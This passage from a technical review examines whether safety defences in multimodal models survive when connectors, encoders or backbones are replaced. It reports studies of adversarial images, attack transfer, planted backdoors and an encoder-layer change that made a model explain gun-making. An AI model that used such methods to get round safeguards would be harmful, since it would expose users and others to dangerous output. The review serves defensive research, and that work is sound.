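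One bridge trained on both connectors' soft tokens gave error rates of 3.09% for Whisper and 4.27% for Moonshine. Evidently a single linear map can translate both, and the earlier failures came from gaps in the training data. This bridge trained for twice as many steps as the others, but halfway through, its error rates were only about 0.2 points higher than theirs.

A much smaller change also made the bridges less effective. The researchers retrained each connector with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, but kept the encoder, backbone, starting weights and order of training data the same. The retrained connectors performed about as well as the originals on Gemma-2, but worse than the originals when used through the bridges fitted on the originals.

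| Connector | On Gemma-2: original | On Gemma-2: retrained | Through the bridge: original | Through the bridge: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine | 4.49% | 4.62% | 4.29% | 6.54% |
| Whisper | 3.24% | 3.36% | 3.22% | 40.49% |

Most recordings were still transcribed fairly well, and the retrained Whisper connector had a median error rate of 5.26%. About half of its total error came from 286 empty outputs, mostly for long recordings, and another fifth came from 68 runaway outputs. The bridge trained on both original connectors wasn't reliably better with the retrained connectors, with error rates of 41.20% for Whisper and 12.78% for Moonshine.

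Chance could partly explain this result, since each configuration had a single training run and the optimiser test covered only one pair of backbones. But it is still a warning for anyone who adds a defence later. Safety training also changes a connector's weights, and may change them more than a new optimiser does. A bridge fitted on the ordinary connector may therefore fail on the defended version, even if both connectors work equally well on the old backbone.

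### Where the soft tokens lie

To find out why the bridges were so specific, Kielian and colleagues compared the directions of 12,000 soft tokens with those of all 163,983 shared word embeddings in Gemma-2's input space. The two kinds of vector hardly overlap. The median cosine similarity between a word embedding and its nearest other word was 0.63. Between a soft token and its nearest word, the median was between 0.12 and 0.14, and no pair exceeded 0.19. No word embedding had a soft token among its ten nearest neighbours.

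Soft tokens were about as long as word embeddings on the Gemma models but almost 13 times as long on Qwen2.5, so length doesn't explain the separation.

The soft tokens form one group per encoder. Fewer than 0.4% of the ten nearest neighbours of Whisper soft tokens came from Moonshine, and none of the ten nearest neighbours of Moonshine soft tokens came from Whisper. For the same encoder, the original and retrained connectors produce soft tokens that are close but not identical. Their median similarity for the same moment of sound was 0.72 for Moonshine and 0.61 for Whisper. Moonshine's retrained connector also lost less accuracy than Whisper's, but two cases are too few to establish that higher similarity goes with a smaller loss.

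Some of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. Gemma-2's input vectors have 2,304 numbers, but a Whisper encoder vector has only 768, so the connector's soft tokens lie in a subspace of at most 769 dimensions. For Moonshine the limit is 417. Fitting a bridge on these soft tokens does not constrain what it does in the remaining dimensions, just as the refit on harmless images in the two-dimensional example left one column of the matrix undetermined. The subspace of one connector contained only 61% to 66% of the squared length of soft tokens from the other connector for the same encoder, and the rest lay in dimensions where the fit did not constrain the bridge.

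Kielian and colleagues also compared each translated soft token with the one that a connector trained directly for Gemma-3 supplies for the same moment of sound. Through the successful bridges, the median similarity was 0.55 for Whisper and 0.62 for Moonshine. It was 0.39 for Whisper through the Moonshine bridge, which partly worked, and 0.11 for Whisper through the bridge trained on transcripts.

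One version of the vocabulary bridge gave a similarity of only 0.08, but its translated soft tokens were about as close to the nearest word embedding as real word embeddings in the same sample were to each other. The backbone still couldn't use them, and the error rate was 273%. A soft token can therefore be close to text without the backbone processing it correctly. This is a reason for caution about defences that try to make image inputs more text-like, including Yang and colleagues' penalty on the distance between soft tokens and caption embeddings, unless tests also show that the backbone responds properly.

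These measurements of where the vectors lie fit the pattern of failures, but they don't prove that position causes the failures. They also come from one pair of backbones and 200 recordings of people reading aloud.

### Starting from the old projector

Other researchers have designed methods specifically to make connectors cheaper to reuse. In an early one, *VPGTrans*, Zhang and colleagues kept the visual module of BLIP-2, an image encoder with a Q-Former, and computed a starting point for the new projector from the old one. With W_s and b_s for the old projector's weights and offset, and W_c and b_c for a linear map fitted between the two models' word embeddings, the combined projector is

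W_t = W_c W_s and b_t = W_c b_s + b_c

This is a projector with a vocabulary bridge built into it. On its own, it gave what Zhang and colleagues call "random performance", which agrees with the later results on speech.

This starting point did save some training. In a transfer between two small OPT language models, the CIDEr score after one pass over the captions was 130.2 with it and 126.1 without it. After three passes, the scores were 133.4 and 132.8, so most of the advantage had gone.

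The complete method keeps the language model frozen throughout. It trains the projector for one pass with the visual module frozen, and then trains both. Moving BLIP-2 from a version of OPT with 2.7 billion parameters to one with 6.7 billion still required a lot of training, with 59 GPU hours and 13.8 million image–text pairs, compared with 631.5 GPU hours and 129 million pairs for the original training.

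Training the projector alone wasn't always enough. When Zhang and colleagues moved a visual module from a small OPT model to a small FlanT5 model, which has a different design, training only the projector gave a CIDEr score of 1.1, compared with a best score of 122.1. Between larger models of the same two types, training only the projector gave 106.5, and the best score was 133.2. When a new projector isn't enough, the Q-Former would therefore be trained further, and nothing in the caption loss would preserve a defence inside it.

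### Soft tokens made from words

A connector can also avoid the translation problem by describing images in terms that both language models share. Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *LangBridge*, chose 19,200 common tokens that occur in both the LLaMA and Qwen vocabularies. For each image patch, their connector produces a weight p_k for every token k, and the soft token is the weighted sum of the backbone's embeddings:

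z = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₁₉₂₀₀e₁₉₂₀₀

When the language model changes, the weights stay the same and the new model's embeddings, whatever their vector size, replace the old ones. For example, an image patch of a green apple might give large weights to "green" and "apple", which have a meaning in both models.

Liao and colleagues trained connectors with one language model and used them with others, including some from a different family. On six of their seven benchmarks, the new systems scored 96% to 104% of what a system with an ordinary projector trained for the new model scored. On the seventh, MMVeT, a harder test of open-ended answers, they scored 89% to 110%.

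These scores come after instruction tuning on 665,000 examples with the new language model, so the method skips only the earlier training on captions. That training may matter less than the scores suggest. Gröger and colleagues skipped it with an ordinary projector, starting the same kind of instruction tuning from random projector weights. Across seven pairs of encoders and language models, their systems scored from 82.5% of the usual average to slightly above it. Liao and colleagues report no such comparison, nor any result for a moved connector before instruction tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the final performance came from the old connector.

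The design may still help with safety. If the connector gives large weights to words such as "gun" or "blood" for a harmful image, a new backbone would receive the embeddings of those words, which its safety training on text has covered. But a weighted sum of many embeddings may not trigger the refusal that the words would trigger in ordinary text. Kielian and colleagues note that their negative results may not apply to connectors of this type, which they didn't test.

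### A projector computed without captions

In October 2026, Gröger and colleagues proposed computing a new projector directly. Their method, PORTAL, measures the average of the encoder's vectors, the 512 directions in which they vary most, and the spread along each direction. It takes the same measurements from the language model's word embeddings and sets the projector's first layer to

W₁ = V_t diag(σ_t / σ_s) V_sᵀ and b₁ = μ_t − W₁μ_s

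Here μ is an average, the columns of V are the main directions, and σ contains the spreads, with s for the encoder and t for the language model. The matrix measures how far an image vector extends along each of the encoder's main directions, rescales that distance, and applies it along one of the language model's main directions. The second layer starts as the identity matrix.

The calculation uses about 1,000 images without captions and takes less than 30 seconds on one GPU. After the usual instruction tuning, the seven systems scored between 96.3% and 106.2% of the average for systems whose projectors were first trained on 558,000 captioned images. With Vicuna and a CLIP encoder, PORTAL followed by training on about 4,000 captions matched the standard system.

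PORTAL pairs directions by rank, matching the encoder's largest to the language model's largest, regardless of what they represent. Nothing in the formula places a picture of a weapon near the word for it, so the correct associations must come from instruction tuning, which changes both the projector and the language model. PORTAL also does not use the old connector, so no defence trained into that connector can carry over. Gröger and colleagues tested PORTAL on images, not on sound.

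The methods differ mainly in which part of the retraining they avoid.

| Method | Kept from the old connector | Training with the new backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge fitted on soft tokens | All of it | Bridge only, on about 281,000 recordings with transcripts |
| *VPGTrans* | Q-Former, and the projector as a starting point | Projector first, then the visual module too, on 13.8 million pairs in the OPT transfer |
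| *LangBridge* | All of it, as a starting point | Instruction tuning on 665,000 examples |
| PORTAL | Nothing | Instruction tuning of projector and language model on 665,000 examples |

### What a bridge might do to a defence

Of these methods, only the bridge leaves the old connector's weights unchanged, but the connector's defence might still lose its effect. None of these experiments measured refusals or attacks, so what follows is inferred from how the bridge works.

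A bridge can't recover information that the connector has removed. If the connector's matrix W_A maps a direction d in the encoder's vectors to zero, then M W_A d is zero for every bridge M. But if the connector only shrinks d to a tenth of its normal size, the bridge can multiply it by ten. Adversarial training like ProEAT's rewards shrinking such directions but doesn't require removing them. A bridge trained on ordinary captions, like a refitted projector, would tend to restore any shrunken directions that help it describe images. Protection against small disturbances might then survive only in directions that are useless for the ordinary task.

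It is more doubtful that learned refusals would survive the move. *ProjLens* linked planted behaviours to a shift of the soft tokens in one direction of the backbone's input space. Training a bridge to produce transcripts or captions doesn't push it to turn that shift into whatever makes the new backbone refuse. If ordinary inputs contain some of the shift, training will favour a translation that doesn't disturb the correct answer, and if they contain none of it, training doesn't determine how the bridge translates that direction.

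The new backbone's own refusals are more likely to work, at least for speech. A harmful sentence consists of the same sounds as harmless ones, so a bridge fitted on many ordinary recordings can probably translate it, and the new backbone may recognise the request and refuse. Harmful images can differ much more from the captioned photographs in a typical training set, so a bridge that works on ordinary pictures could still translate them badly.

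## Carrying a safety direction from one model to another

A speech bridge has to translate everything the connector supplies, whereas a safety direction is a single vector. Several research groups have moved a safety direction from one model to another using a map fitted on harmless text. These experiments are the best evidence that a safety intervention can transfer between models, but none of them involves a connector.

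### From a language model to an image generator

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) found a safety direction in a language model and used it to make image generators produce fewer unsafe pictures. In these generators, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a second network turns the vectors into a picture. The researchers applied the direction to the text encoder's output, so it acts between two networks, as a connector does.

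The method has four steps. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of prompts, each describing nearly the same scene with and without an unsafe detail, such as a man lying on a pavement and a bloodied corpse in the same place. With h_s(x) for the average of the language model's final-layer vectors for prompt x, the direction is

v_s = average of [h_s(safe prompt) − h_s(unsafe prompt)]

Next, they ran 27,000 harmless texts, from Wikipedia articles and photo captions, through both models and subtracted each model's average vector. They used most of these texts to fit a map W from the language model's vectors, H_s, to the text encoder's, H_t. They compared three kinds of map:

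- a rotation, W = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition H_t H_sᵀ = UΣVᵀ
- a linear map, chosen to minimise ‖W H_s − H_t‖² + λ‖W‖²
- a small neural network with one layer of 1,024 units

A map fitted on harmless text may stretch or shrink the safety direction, so the third step resets its length:

v_t = β ‖v_s‖ · W v_s / ‖W v_s‖

Here β is the median length of the harmless vectors in the target divided by their median length in the source. Without this step, the mapped directions had a weaker and less consistent effect. Finally, the researchers added αv_t to the vector of every token in the prompt, where α sets the strength.

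### Results on four generators

The main test used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Two automatic detectors checked each picture, and the attack success rate is the share that at least one flagged. The table gives this rate for directions from Llama-3.1-8B, followed in brackets by FID, a measure of how much a set of pictures differs from a reference set. Lower is better for both.

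| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 (29.2) | 0.286 (34.5) | 0.384 (31.5) | 0.304 (31.7) |
| Random | 0.281 (31.8) | 0.299 (36.6) | 0.222 (42.1) | 0.171 (45.8) |
| Learned in the target | 0.085 (35.3) | 0.096 (43.5) | 0.163 (34.6) | 0.091 (42.1) |
| Carried, rotation | 0.038 (34.4) | 0.035 (49.1) | 0.087 (43.1) | 0.002 (73.5) |
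| Carried, linear map | 0.110 (35.5) | 0.124 (42.4) | 0.171 (33.9) | 0.105 (42.2) |
| Carried, small network | 0.114 (34.4) | 0.124 (41.8) | 0.184 (33.6) | 0.121 (42.7) |

The direction carried over by the linear map worked almost as well as one learned in the target model from unsafe prompts, with about the same image quality. The small network did no better, which suggests that a linear map captures most of what can be carried over.

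The rotation gave the lowest attack success, but often made the pictures worse. On Z-Image-Turbo it nearly eliminated flagged pictures, but FID more than doubled and the pictures matched their captions much less well. On Flux1-Schnell the pictures were no worse than with the target's own direction. Mistral-7B's rotated direction brought attack success slightly lower there, to 0.033, but with an FID of 48.7. Poppi and colleagues attribute the 0.033 to Llama-3.1-8B in the banner of their project page, but to Mistral-7B in the page's list of results and in the paper.

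The rotated direction may have outperformed the target's own direction partly because it pushed the model harder, since the comparison fixes α but not the length of the target's own vector. The lead also reversed on another set of prompts, where Llama's rotated direction left Flux1-Schnell at 0.076, compared with 0.040 for the direction learned in the target.

Random directions also lowered attack success on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so general disruption explains part of the improvement on those two models. It can't explain all of the improvement, because the linear map lowered attack success further and damaged the pictures less.

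Transfer was least successful from Qwen3.5-9B to Flux1-Dev, where the linear map removed only 44% of flagged pictures. Qwen3.5 was the weakest source for both Flux models, whose steered text encoder is T5. With a linear map, it was the best source for Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose text encoders belong to the Qwen family. A shared origin may help a little, but the differences are small.

### The same direction without a map

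Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried a transfer without a map. They studied LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They found one direction in LLaDA that strongly affected refusal in both English and Chinese. When they applied it unchanged to Llama 3 8B, it had no measurable effect on refusals or on a separate safety score.

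Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to LLaDA's type of model, but their experiment can't establish that. They didn't fit a map between the two models, which might have made the transfer work. As in the earlier example with swapped axes, an unmapped direction can fail even between two models that represent refusal in the same way. Both models use vectors of 4,096 numbers, and two unrelated directions in such a space have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so an intervention on one barely affects the other.

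### Refusal directions between language models

Work on mapped transfer between language models began to appear in 2025. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that a linear map plus a constant shift relates the internal vectors of different models, and used such maps to steer large models with directions from small ones. In the same year, Oozeer and colleagues transferred interventions for refusal and for removing backdoors. According to *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), Oozeer's team used models of up to three billion parameters and fitted each map on data from the task itself. Their success therefore doesn't show that harmless data are enough to fit a map that transfers such interventions.

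Armstrong and colleagues tested that directly, with 11 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each source model, they took the difference between the average vectors for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They then mapped this refusal direction into another model, added it while the model answered harmless prompts, and counted refusals. They compared the result with the target's own refusal direction:

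recovery = (refusals with carried direction − refusals with none) / (refusals with own direction − refusals with none)

If the target model's own direction raises refusals from 2% to 52% and the carried direction raises them to 27%, recovery is 50%. The table gives averages over 100 pairs of models.

| Text used to fit the map | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 600 maths questions | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% |
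| Ordinary questions, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions from other datasets | 88% |
| Ordinary questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions | 102% |

Random directions recovered at most 1%. The map never received labels for the added instructions, so it improved just from having examples of both kinds. With ordinary questions alone, recovery ranged from 12% when the target was Qwen2.5-7B to 81% when it was Gemma-2-2B.

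Because the refused prompts were harmless, this experiment measures whether the carried direction causes refusals, not whether it makes a model safer. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing safety in *PRISM*. They studied models that use software tools. Such models sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but issue the harmful command anyway. They estimated a direction in a small model, fitted a map on harmless tool use, and applied the direction to a larger model of the same family. The rate of unsafe commands fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral 14B and by 35.15 in Llama 70B. Across all their experiments, accuracy on ordinary tool use fell by at most 2.84 points.

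The size of the Llama result is uncertain, because the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the commands. Only the map was free of harmful data, since Bonás and colleagues also chose the strength of the intervention based on how the larger model handled a separate set of harmful requests.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines directions linked to broad misbehaviour that emerges after narrow training. Transferring these directions across four model families reduced one form of the misbehaviour by 13 to 46 points, but random directions of the same size did about as well, so the effect wasn't specific to the directions transferred. Within a single model, random directions had almost no effect.

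### Why harmless data can be enough

The earlier refit on harmless images lost the defence because those images never varied along the direction that mattered. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose that the two models' vectors really are related by a linear map plus noise, and that the developer estimates the map with a penalty λ on large weights, as in the linear map above. Take a principal direction of the source's vectors, and let s be the sum of the training texts' squared distances from their average along it. The fitted map carries that direction at

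s / (s + λ)

of its correct strength. If s is nine times λ, 90% gets through. If the texts don't vary along the direction at all, nothing does, whatever the true relation between the models.

A safety direction usually combines many principal directions, and the map shrinks each by a different amount. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score c as the length that remains after this shrinking, divided by the original length. The angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own then satisfies

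sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions gave the refusal direction an average coverage of 0.88, which allows an angle of about 28 degrees even if κ is 1. With all the harmful and harmless instructions added, coverage was 0.995 and the corresponding angle about 6 degrees. Recovery averaged 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95, and 4% in runs below 0.8.

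So the training texts have to vary along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but they don't have to contain harmful requests. This probably helps explain the results with image generators. Encyclopaedia articles cover wars, crimes and diseases, and photo captions describe people in many situations, so the 27,000 harmless texts may vary considerably along a direction for violence or nudity. Poppi and colleagues didn't measure this variation, so this is only a plausible explanation.

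Coverage also depends on the form of the input. Another of Armstrong and colleagues' directions identified correct answers to science questions. When the ordinary training data included 600 questions from the same test without candidate answers, recovery was only 16%. Adding questions with candidate answers raised recovery to 88%.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a test unrelated to safety. The researchers took directions that control which language a model replies in and carried them between two Gemma models. For one Bulgarian–English task, the smaller model's own direction worked 31% of the time and the carried one 1%. Directions for languages common in web text transferred better.

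### Safety as a reusable weight update

Carrying a safety direction to another model leaves that model's weights unchanged. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, instead transfer trained weights, which makes their method more like reusing a connector. They start with a safe language model and a copy whose safety they deliberately weakened. They then train an update for each layer of the copy until the copy behaves like the original on harmful requests. Each update is a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, so it has far fewer parameters than the layer it changes.

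They keep the updates for layers whose vectors are longest on harmful inputs relative to harmless ones. To protect a model that someone has fine-tuned for another task, they change each selected layer ℓ to

W_ℓ + α_ℓ ΔW_ℓ

Only the coefficients α_ℓ are trainable. They start at 1, and the developer adjusts them using a few safety examples from the target's domain.

Wang, Kou and colleagues tested this on five language models, each fine-tuned on four classification or reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy rose slightly, from 90.06% to 90.12%, but only because of a gain on GLM-4. The other four models lost about 0.3 points on average. The safety gain was 21.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. These accuracy tests don't measure whether the models also refused more harmless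 requests in conversation.

Fitting the coefficients made little difference. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate on one benchmark was 49.6% after fine-tuning, 36.0% with every coefficient left at 1, and 34.6% with fitted coefficients. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from weights that Wang, Kou and colleagues hadn't adjusted to the target.

That is direct evidence that trained safety weights can work after the weights around them have changed. But the updates transfer only between fine-tuned versions of the same model. Each of the five models needed its own set, and no set transferred from, for example, Qwen to Llama. Like the backdoors in *ProjLens*, an update depends on particular input and output directions. A fine-tuned model largely inherits these from its parent, but there is no reason to expect an unrelated model to share them. For a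 connector, the equivalent case is training the backbone further, not replacing it.

### From a direction to a connector

A connector is harder to carry to another model than a direction is, because the connector's output depends on its input. The image-generator experiments added the same vector to every prompt, harmful or not, so the intervention didn't depend on detecting harm. A connector that makes the backbone refuse has to change the soft tokens more for some images than for others.

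*VERS* (2026) is a rare study that carries both a direction and trained modules between models, all from the Qwen3 family. The direction reduces how much doubt a model expresses while reasoning, and with linear maps it worked at every size tested, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two modules on the smallest model, one to describe an internal vector in words and one to rebuild the vector from that description. On that model, the rebuilt vectors captured 63% of the variation in the originals. When linear maps connected the unchanged modules to larger models, the figure fell to between 33% and 39%. The modules have nothing to do with safety, but the loss occurred within one model family and with maps fitted for each target, so a connector could easily lose as much.

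The two models' layers may not match either. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fitted activation maps between 42 pairs of language models using about a thousand general conversations. Each layer of the target model corresponded best to a band of source layers. A connector acts only at the language model's input. Even if a map translates the connector's soft tokens well, the new language model may process them differently in the layers where refusal begins.

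Another advantage of a safety direction is that the developer can rescale it. If a map shrinks the direction to a third of its proper length, the developer can lengthen it again before adding it, as Poppi and colleagues do, though this doesn't correct its angle. The developer can't separately lengthen a defence inside a connector, because it is mixed with everything else the connector supplies. A bridge fitted on ordinary pictures could therefore preserve the direction of a learned refusal but pass it on too weakly to trigger a refusal.

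For some connectors, it might be possible to separate the safety training from the rest of what the connector learned. *ProjLens* found that much of the change caused by a planted behaviour was a shift of the soft tokens in one direction. A developer could estimate that shift for safety training, map it to the new backbone and rescale it. Speech bridges fitted on text failed, which suggests that the map would have to be fitted on soft tokens. The coverage results suggest including some soft tokens from harmful images.

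Even then, the old connector might not be worth keeping for its defence. Armstrong and colleagues also built a refusal direction directly in each target model, using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. This direction recovered 97% of the effect, compared with 103% for one carried over from another model using the same prompts.

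## Replacing the encoder or reading it at another layer

Replacing the encoder doesn't change the backbone's own ability to refuse, but it changes the vectors the connector receives. The effect depends on how much those vectors differ. In the mildest case, researchers trained the new encoder to imitate the old one. Others used independently trained encoders, or kept the same encoder and gave the connector vectors from an earlier layer. None of these experiments moved a safety-trained connector, but several measured robustness or harmful answers after the change.

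### An encoder trained to imitate the old one

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retrained LLaVA's CLIP encoder to resist adversarial images and left the rest of the model alone. Their method is FARE, which also produced the hardened encoder in the comparison with ProEAT. With E for the original encoder and E′ for the copy in training, the loss for an image x is

L(x) = max over z of ‖E′(z) − E(x)‖²

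where z can be any image whose pixel values differ from those of x by at most ε. Each training step searches for the z that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the original one, then adjusts E′ to shrink the distance. E stays frozen, which rules out the trivial solution that ProEAT's loss allows.

The undisturbed image x is itself one of the allowed values of z, so

‖E′(x) − E(x)‖² ≤ L(x)

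A small loss therefore means that the new encoder maps both the clean image and its disturbed copies close to the old encoder's vector for the clean image. If the connector enlarges differences by at most a factor K, the soft tokens for all these images lie within K√L(x) of the old soft tokens for the clean one. This swap is unusually favourable because the connector, and any defence inside it, would receive familiar inputs, which an independently trained encoder does not guarantee.

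The training took two passes over ImageNet, without labels, and about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. For comparison, an earlier method called TeCoA trains CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet pictures correctly. Its loss depends only on the angles between image vectors and the vectors for ImageNet's class names, so the image vectors can change length or shift relative to the vectors for other words. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes this weakness as overfitting. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with its connector and backbone unchanged. Caption scores are CIDEr, and the attack changes pixels by up to 4/255.

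| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 27.6% | 10.9% |

TeCoA and FARE used the same pictures and the same size of disturbance, so FARE's better clean scores are good evidence that imitation helps when nobody refits the connector. In another test, an attacker trying to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE.

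Schlarmann and colleagues also sent LLaVA 40 harmful text requests with an unaltered image. It gave 12 harmful answers with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. This directly measures safety before and after an encoder swap without a refit, but the test is small and the harmful text never passed through the connector. With adversarial images made separately for each model, LLaVA gave 24 harmful answers with the original encoder and 15 with FARE at a perturbation limit of 16/255, and 36 and 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this test may overestimate robustness.

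The imitation is also imperfect. The loss covers only the single vector that CLIP uses to summarise an image, while LLaVA takes patch vectors from an earlier layer. Including all the vectors in the loss did not help, so the patch vectors evidently stay close enough to the originals for captioning. But the new encoder handles some kinds of image much worse than others. When the researchers used CLIP alone to classify pictures, FARE raised accuracy on one collection of everyday objects from 83.3% to 84.7%, but lowered it on satellite photographs from 62.6% to 18.3%. Harmful pictures may also differ enough from ImageNet's that their vectors change substantially, which could cause a connector trained to recognise them to fail.

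### Encoders that don't imitate CLIP

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping an encoder close to CLIP limits how robust it can become. They joined LLaVA to several encoders that were not kept close to CLIP. For each one, they had to train a new projector on captions and then train the projector and backbone on instructions. An old projector would be unlikely to work with these encoders without retraining, since even speech bridges fitted on one encoder's soft tokens mostly failed on another's.

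Before the full training, the researchers screened encoders by fitting a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and testing whether the mapped vectors still matched the right class names under attack. Encoders from the AdvXL family, which had learned from adversarial versions of captioned web images, did well, while those trained only on ImageNet did poorly.

The complete LLaVA models followed the same pattern. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets and four question sets, under a stronger attack than in the previous table, with changes of up to 8/255.

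| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | ImageNet, imitating CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-G | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Captioned web images | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

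The best encoder scored three times as high as FARE on captioning under attack and lost less performance on clean images. But the encoders that add the most robustness require a new connector, so a developer who adopted one would have to replace a safety-trained connector.

Retraining the connector and backbone did little for FARE itself. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, LLaVA with FARE kept 89% of its clean score when Schlarmann and colleagues tested it without retraining, and 90% when Malik and colleagues tested it with retraining. The two experiments used different image resolutions, but the similar results suggest that most of the loss comes from the encoder rather than from a mismatch with the old connector.

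A robust encoder protects the model less if the developer trains it further or uses it alongside the old one. When Malik and colleagues also updated the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder during adversarial instruction training, the captioning score under the strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. In another experiment, they gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and ordinary CLIP. Under a weaker attack, the combined model scored 10.9 on COCO, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone and 8.4 for CLIP alone.

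They also paired about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text with adversarial images made for each model. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the models gave 573 toxic answers with CLIP, 274 with FARE and 217 with AdvXLCLIP-L. At 128/255, where the perturbation is plainly visible, they gave 541, 626 and 271, so FARE no longer had an advantage over CLIP. They report no count for unperturbed images, so it is hard to tell how many of the toxic answers the attack caused.

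### Why adversarial images often fail on a new encoder

Malik and colleagues made adversarial images for four LLaVA models with the same language model but different encoders, then tested every model on all the images. The table gives COCO captioning scores at 8/255.

| Images made for | Shown to CLIP | Shown to FARE | Shown to AdvXL-H | Shown to AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (clean) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
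| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

They conclude that transfer depends mainly on the encoder and is strong between related encoders. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Attack images made for FARE severely damaged the performance of CLIP, the model FARE started from, but those made for CLIP hardly affected FARE. Images made for AdvXL-H lowered FARE's performance by 21 points, but that of AdvXL-G, a relative of AdvXL-H, by only 15. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) likewise found that attacks that transfer from one model to another don't necessarily transfer back.

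Schlarmann and colleagues provide clearer evidence that the encoder matters. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA, but a different language model and a cross-attention connector. Adversarial images made for OpenFlamingo still cut LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images made for LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that different encoders rely on different regions of the same image, which may be one reason why transfer between them is weaker.

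Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general explanation, which starts from two models that compute the same function in different coordinates. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) with H numbers and outputs w · φ(x). The second uses the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two always give the same output, so any change to the input affects both equally. But suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal vector. The outputs then change by

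first model: w · δ

second model: w · Qδ

If Q is a random rotation, the attack that works best on the first model typically has only about 1/√H of its effect on the second. Similarly, a refusal direction barely affects another language model if it isn't mapped first. A connector that responds to one direction in the old encoder's vectors has the same problem when the encoder is replaced.

Their experiments mostly fit this account. Among image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, attacks on pixels transferred well, but attacks on internal layers usually didn't. Soft tokens trained to make one language model comply with harmful requests rarely worked on independently developed models. They did work across fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, and the internal vectors of those versions had cosine similarities above 0.9.

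Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why text attacks transfer between models, when earlier studies of vision-language models had failed to transfer images that make a model comply with harmful requests. They found no pair of models with similar image vectors after the projector, so they propose that an image acts more like a change inside the model than like shared input. This is an analogy and doesn't follow from the proof, which would count pixels as shared input. The transfer between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA also shows that different connectors don't always stop an adversarial image.

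The attacker's aim may explain the difference. To spoil a caption, an image only has to move the encoder's vectors far from where they should be, but to produce a particular answer, it has to move them to a specific place. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that attacks aimed at a chosen output transfer notably better between models with similar encoders.

### The same encoder at an earlier layer

A developer can also change the connector's input without replacing the encoder. All the layers of LLaVA's CLIP encoder produce vectors of the same size, so the projector accepts vectors from any of them, although it learned from only one. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, tested what happens when the projector receives the output of an earlier layer l:

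y = L(C(E_l(x)), q)

They paired harmful text requests with harmless images and found more harmful answers in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2 Vision. In one example, LLaVA-NeXT refused to explain how to make a gun when it used the normal layer, but complied when it used layer 10 or 11.

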